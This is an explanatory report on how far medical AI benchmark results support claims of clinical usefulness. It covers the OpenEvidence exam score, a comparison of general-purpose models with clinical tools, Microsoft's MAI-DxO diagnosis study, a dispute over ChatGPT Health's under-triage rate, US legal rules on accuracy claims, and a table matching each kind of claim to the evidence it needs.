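In summer 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for doctors, announced that it had created the first AI to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam (USMLE). Kucharski recalls that people widely shared the result as evidence of the tool's ability.

The USMLE consists of three exams, and its official reports give either a pass or fail or a three-digit score, not a percentage of correct answers, so no candidate can get 100% from the examiners. The 100% in the headline must come from a set of exam questions that the company ran and marked itself. The headline leaves out which questions these were, how many there were, whether they included images, how many attempts the system had, and whether the questions were already public, in which case the system might have been trained on them.

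A system that makes no mistakes on n questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n on similar questions, with 95% confidence. This limit is 3% for 100 questions and 1% for 300. To get a perfect score on MedQA, a system would also have to match every error in the answer key. A small set of official sample questions might have no such errors, which is another reason to name the question set used.

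Even if the score is right, the system that achieved it may not be the one doctors use. At most a few months later, researchers put 500 MedQA questions to OpenEvidence's public website, and general-purpose models scored higher, so the website must have missed some questions. The company may have tested a different version or used different settings. The announcement supports the claim that one system correctly answered one set of questions, which is impressive but is weak evidence of the product's value in a clinic.

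### General-purpose models against clinical tools

Those MedQA results come from *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Vishwanath and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a tool based on a widely used medical reference work. The general-purpose models did better on 500 MedQA questions and on 500 HealthBench conversations.

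The third test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT during normal work. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received three ratings for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, on a scale from 1 to 4. Google's AI Overview, the free summary above search results, served as a comparison.

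| System | Mean rating | Declined to answer | Problems noted in low-rated answers | Of these, omissions that affect safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% | 19 | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% | 33 | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% | 52 | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% | 20 | 3 |

All twelve clinicians rated the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Claude scored 0.28 points higher than OpenEvidence, a gap equivalent to about one rating in four being a point lower. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with a mean of 2.84.

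The first version of the paper used only MedQA and HealthBench, without these questions, according to the published review file. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the sole judge of the HealthBench replies. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity", because OpenAI had built the benchmark, the judge and one of the leading models. The reviewer also objected that both tests were public, that no clinician had rated any answers, and that the researchers used an API for the general-purpose models but a browser for the clinical tools.

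Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the clinicians' questions, which no model could have seen in training. They also replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with a majority vote of three models, but these were the same general-purpose models they were testing. The reviewer still objected, writing, "We are being played by the tech companies." In the final version, the clinicians' ratings are the primary evidence and HealthBench is supplementary.

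The researchers had a reasonable answer to the complaint about browsers, which was that the clinical tools offer no public programming interface. They refused to match the length and format of the answers because doctors have to read whatever a product gives them. That is right for a comparison of products, but it means the result can't show whether the clinical tools have worse medical knowledge or just present it badly.

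The clinical tools also answered MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025, while the general-purpose models answered them in February 2026. This gave the general-purpose models an advantage of several months on the two public tests. All the systems answered the clinicians' questions in February, which makes that comparison fairer.

According to Kucharski, OpenEvidence criticised the paper on LinkedIn, arguing that other models had already seen the benchmark questions and that HealthBench rewards arbitrary points of style. For example, it said its tool lost 20% for not using a particular email header. It also pointed out that the researchers had added the clinicians' questions only after reviewers complained. The first two objections are partly valid for the public tests. Peer review is meant to prompt better evidence, but the researchers did design the new test already knowing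 which result would support their paper. The objection that models had already seen the questions also applies to OpenEvidence's own 100% score, if that score came from public exam questions.

The clinicians' questions came from people who had chosen to ask a GPT model. A doctor who wants to check a drug dose may use a reference tool instead, so the sample may overrepresent the requests that general-purpose models handle well.

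UpToDate's low score also depends on how the raters treated its refusals. If each refusal got the lowest mark of 1, its mean for the questions it answered was (3.17 − 0.19) / 0.81, or 3.68. Gemini's mean, adjusted in the same way, would be about 3.67. UpToDate might then have scored low because it refused too many questions, rather than because its answers were worse. A refusal is a fault if the question was reasonable, but a good decision if the tool had no reliable source.

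The raters agreed poorly about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20. Most disagreements were by only one point, and much of this noise averages out over 300 sets of ratings per system. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful answers or invented facts, but this offers limited reassurance, because even a system that gave no harmful answers to the 100 questions could have a true rate of almost 3%.

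The study is good evidence that, for the questions they ask a chatbot, clinicians at one hospital system would prefer general-purpose models' answers. It didn't test whether doctors make better decisions after reading those answers. One reviewer pointed to NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful medical recommendations, on which a specialised tool narrowly beat the best general-purpose model. Hospitals could reasonably choose different products depending on whether they care most about avoiding harm or about clear answers.

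### Microsoft's step-by-step diagnosis

In June 2025 Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, a system it said was over four times as accurate as experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind this claim. The test turns 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis.

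A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or model asks for. (Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle", in another sense of the word.) If the doctor or model orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis. A judge model then decides whether the doctor's or model's diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would stay largely the same.

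MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for errors. The results with OpenAI's o3 were:

| | Correct diagnosis | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | $5,600 |
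| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

The last column is the cost per case divided by the accuracy. The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems did slightly better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain their lead.

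The doctors' working conditions explain more of the result. Of the 21 doctors, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Microsoft also barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because the cases were published and the doctors could have found them. In the company's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) acknowledge that the doctors also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult, and say this allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". Measuring unaided performance is defensible, but doctors can usually look things up when they treat patients.

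A later version of the study in *Science* relaxed this restriction. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal cases, compared with 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors without them. It also reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47% on a new set of more typical emergency department cases.

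MAI-DxO scores nearly four times as high as the doctors. The ratio falls to 2.3 when the doctors can look things up, and to 1.7 on the more ordinary cases. That is still a large lead, but nobody has tested how much of it would remain against a team of specialists.

The selection of cases also limits the claim. Journals publish cases because they are difficult and instructive, and Nori and colleagues say that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test can't measure false alarms. Suppose one person in 1,000 with a certain cough has a rare lung disease, and a system flags every such case but also 5% of the others. It would score 100% on a test made up of patients with the disease, but in a clinic about 50 people would have unnecessary tests for each case it found. The emergency cases in the 2026 version make the mix somewhat more realistic.

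Most of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. The Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) states that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases at about $8,400 per case. Adding the MAI-DxO orchestrator raised accuracy by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case. It also raised the newer GPT-5.5's score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at a similar cost. The orchestrator seems most useful for difficult cases and weaker models.

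The report wrongly describes these sums as the cost of running the AI. They are estimates of what the tests and visits would cost the patient or insurer, based on one US health system's price list. Running the model cost about 15 cents per case in the 2025 study.

The claim for the orchestrator is strongest on cost, because models without it tend to order too much. In the 2025 results, o3 on its own spent 2.6 times as much as the doctors, while MAI-DxO with a limited budget spent 19% less. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a separate study of 200 cases in which models' recommended tests and referrals cost 3.2 times as much as physicians'.

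The cost estimates don't show that a hospital would save money, because they leave out the cost of treating false alarms, the risks of invasive tests, and what happens after a wrong diagnosis. The doctors' cost per correct diagnosis looks very high partly because they were working on cases they would normally have referred.

Microsoft's caveats are clearer than its headline. King and Nori say that the system is "not yet approved for clinical use" and needs testing on everyday illnesses. The company plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will receive normal care and separately talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with the physicians'. This will test the system on real patients, including some with nothing seriously wrong. Because its advice won't guide their treatment, the study can't show whether that advice would improve their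 health.

### When a low score may be unfair

Benchmarks can also make a system look worse than it is. In early 2026, researchers reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, had underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies in their test, a figure that made headlines. This kind of error, called under-triage, can kill someone who stays at home instead of going to hospital.

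Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team, who replied that the researchers had given the model invented cases and made it choose one multiple-choice answer after a single message, with no chance to ask questions. The failures came from only two clinical scenarios, about 85% of them from one. When OpenAI ran the same cases and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more information in over 80% of those that had looked dangerous. A group at Macquarie University in Australia also argued, in a preprint, that the under-triage rate depends heavily on the test's format.

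Suppose a test has four emergencies, each in 16 slightly different versions, and a model fails every version of two of them. Its failure rate is 50%, but that figure is nearly worthless as an estimate for emergencies in general, because two failures out of four are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. Treating the 64 answers as independent would give a margin of error of only 12 points, which is far too narrow. The finding that a model consistently misjudges a particular emergency could still be very important, especially if that emergency is common.

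OpenAI's rerun is less convincing, because asking a question isn't the same as giving the right advice. Under-triage would fall from 52% to about 10% or less if every question led to the right advice, but it could stay near 52% if the questions made no difference. A person who is struggling to breathe may need to hear "call an ambulance" before anything else. OpenAI's figure also covers only cases that had gone badly, so it doesn't show whether the natural format delayed help in emergencies that the model had previously recognised. Real users may also answer badly, as many participants in the Oxford experiment did by leaving out important symptoms.

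Judging a product unsafe from a low score requires most of the same assumptions as judging it safe from a high score. The test has to resemble actual use, and the cases have to represent the emergencies people bring. Neither the 52% figure nor OpenAI's reply establishes how often ChatGPT Health misjudges an emergency. A better test would cover many emergencies, let people talk to the model, and grade both the final advice and how long it took to arrive.

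Developers have an incentive to find these faults only in tests their models fail. Kucharski asks whether people would have dismissed the licensing exam as unrepresentative if OpenEvidence had done badly on it. A developer can address this suspicion by stating before a test what result it would accept as bad.

### What the law requires of an accuracy claim

In the United States, a company can break the law by advertising a misleading accuracy figure, even if no patient is harmed. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

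Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it has to explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. It also has to tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products. To support a rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on what the company counted as severe and who did the checking.

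The settlement applied Texas's general law against deceptive trade practices, so a state can act without a special AI law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. For claims about health benefits, its 2022 guidance generally expects randomised controlled trials in people. A developer that advertises a MedQA score therefore needs evidence that it ran the test properly, but the score is not the kind of evidence it would need to claim that its product makes patients healthier.

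A company that advertised a model's accuracy on medical exam questions as its accuracy with patients would risk an accusation like the one the FTC made against Workado in 2025. Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and, according to the FTC, advertised it as 98% accurate when independent testing on general text had found 53%. The FTC alleged that the company had developed the underlying model for academic writing only.

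The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from what the software is for. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives its recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

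The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It had previously treated software that gives one specific recommendation as a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A benchmark score doesn't change which category a product falls into. A very high score may make the last condition harder to meet, because a doctor who has heard that a tool scores 100% has less reason to check its sources. A chatbot that advises patients directly can't use this exemption, although it may still avoid regulation if its maker offers it only for general information. When the FDA does review a product as a device, the maker has to provide evidence for the specific intended use, and exam accuracy alone is unlikely to be enough.

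### Whether any benchmark can establish readiness

A position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning makes a strong case that benchmarks can't establish that a medical model is ready for use. Readiness depends on who will use the model, which patients they see, and what happens when it makes a mistake. However good the questions are, the benchmark score is the same whether a hospital gives the model to a specialist who checks every answer or to a frightened parent at night, though the first use could be safe and the second dangerous.

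Better benchmarks can narrow the gap by including realistic conversations, messy records and cases with no disease. They still rely on assumptions about how people will respond, which can be wrong. In the Oxford experiment, simulated patients did much better than real ones with the same models.

The best reply is that trials have a similar problem. A trial shows that one version of a model helped in one setting, and the developer has often replaced that version by the time the results appear. The large Kenyan trial published in 2026 tested a tool that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Health systems could not run a new trial for every update, so they will need a cheaper test of whether the new version is at least as good as the old one.

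Regulators approve some blood pressure drugs because they lower blood pressure, without waiting for data on strokes, since earlier trials showed that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Benchmark scores could support clinical claims in the same way if trials showed that models with higher scores led to better results for patients, but nobody has shown this for MedQA or HealthBench.

The reply therefore doesn't justify using today's scores to claim that a model is ready for clinical use, but it does support using benchmarks to exclude models that lack basic knowledge, find dangerous errors before any patient is at risk, and detect updates that make a model worse. Trials can then focus on the few systems that pass.

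### Matching the evidence to the claim

MedCheck, a checklist introduced in 2025, helps with the first part of the chain. Its 46 criteria cover five stages of a medical benchmark, from design to maintenance. Its developers applied it to 53 benchmarks and found that many had weak links to clinical practice and did too little about test questions appearing in training data. Many also failed to test whether models stay accurate when a question changes slightly, or whether they can indicate when an answer is uncertain.

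MedCheck assesses benchmarks rather than models, using 46 criteria. A score from a benchmark that met all of them would be more trustworthy, but it would still not show what doctors or patients do with the answers.

The survey by Ye and colleagues sorts medical models into four levels of autonomy. Models at the lowest level give information, and those at the second transform it, for example by summarising a record. Models at the third level support decisions, and those at the fourth are agents that carry out tasks under supervision. Each higher level should require stronger evidence, because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake. A wrong fact in a reference tool may be harmless if a doctor checks it, but an agent can order the wrong drug before anyone notices the mistake.

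The table combines these two ideas with the lessons from the four cases. It is a guide to what a reader should ask for, not a legal standard.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "It scores 95% on this test." | The exact questions, model version, settings and number of runs, with a margin of error and a check of the answer key |
| "It knows more medicine than its rival." | Both systems' answers to the same questions, collected at about the same time, including questions that neither could have seen |
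| "It answers clinicians' questions well." (gives information) | Questions from the clinicians who will use it, ratings by clinicians who don't know which system wrote the answers, and separate counts of refusals and harmful errors |
| "It summarises records accurately." (transforms information) | A clear definition of a serious error, and checks by people on enough real records to support the advertised rate |
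| "It diagnoses better than doctors." | A realistic mix of patients, including healthy ones, and doctors from the right specialty with their normal resources |
| "It helps doctors make better decisions." (supports decisions) | A randomised comparison of doctors working with and without it |
| "It is safe for the public to use." | Conversations with real users about many different emergencies, marked on the final advice, followed by monitoring after release |
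| "It can carry out tasks under supervision." (acts as an agent) | A trial in the actual hospital system with limited permissions, and a count of the mistakes that supervisors catch and miss |
| "It improves patients' health." | A randomised trial that measures health outcomes |
| "The new version is as good as the one in the trial." | A comparison of both versions on a test whose scores are known to track the trial's outcomes, followed by monitoring |
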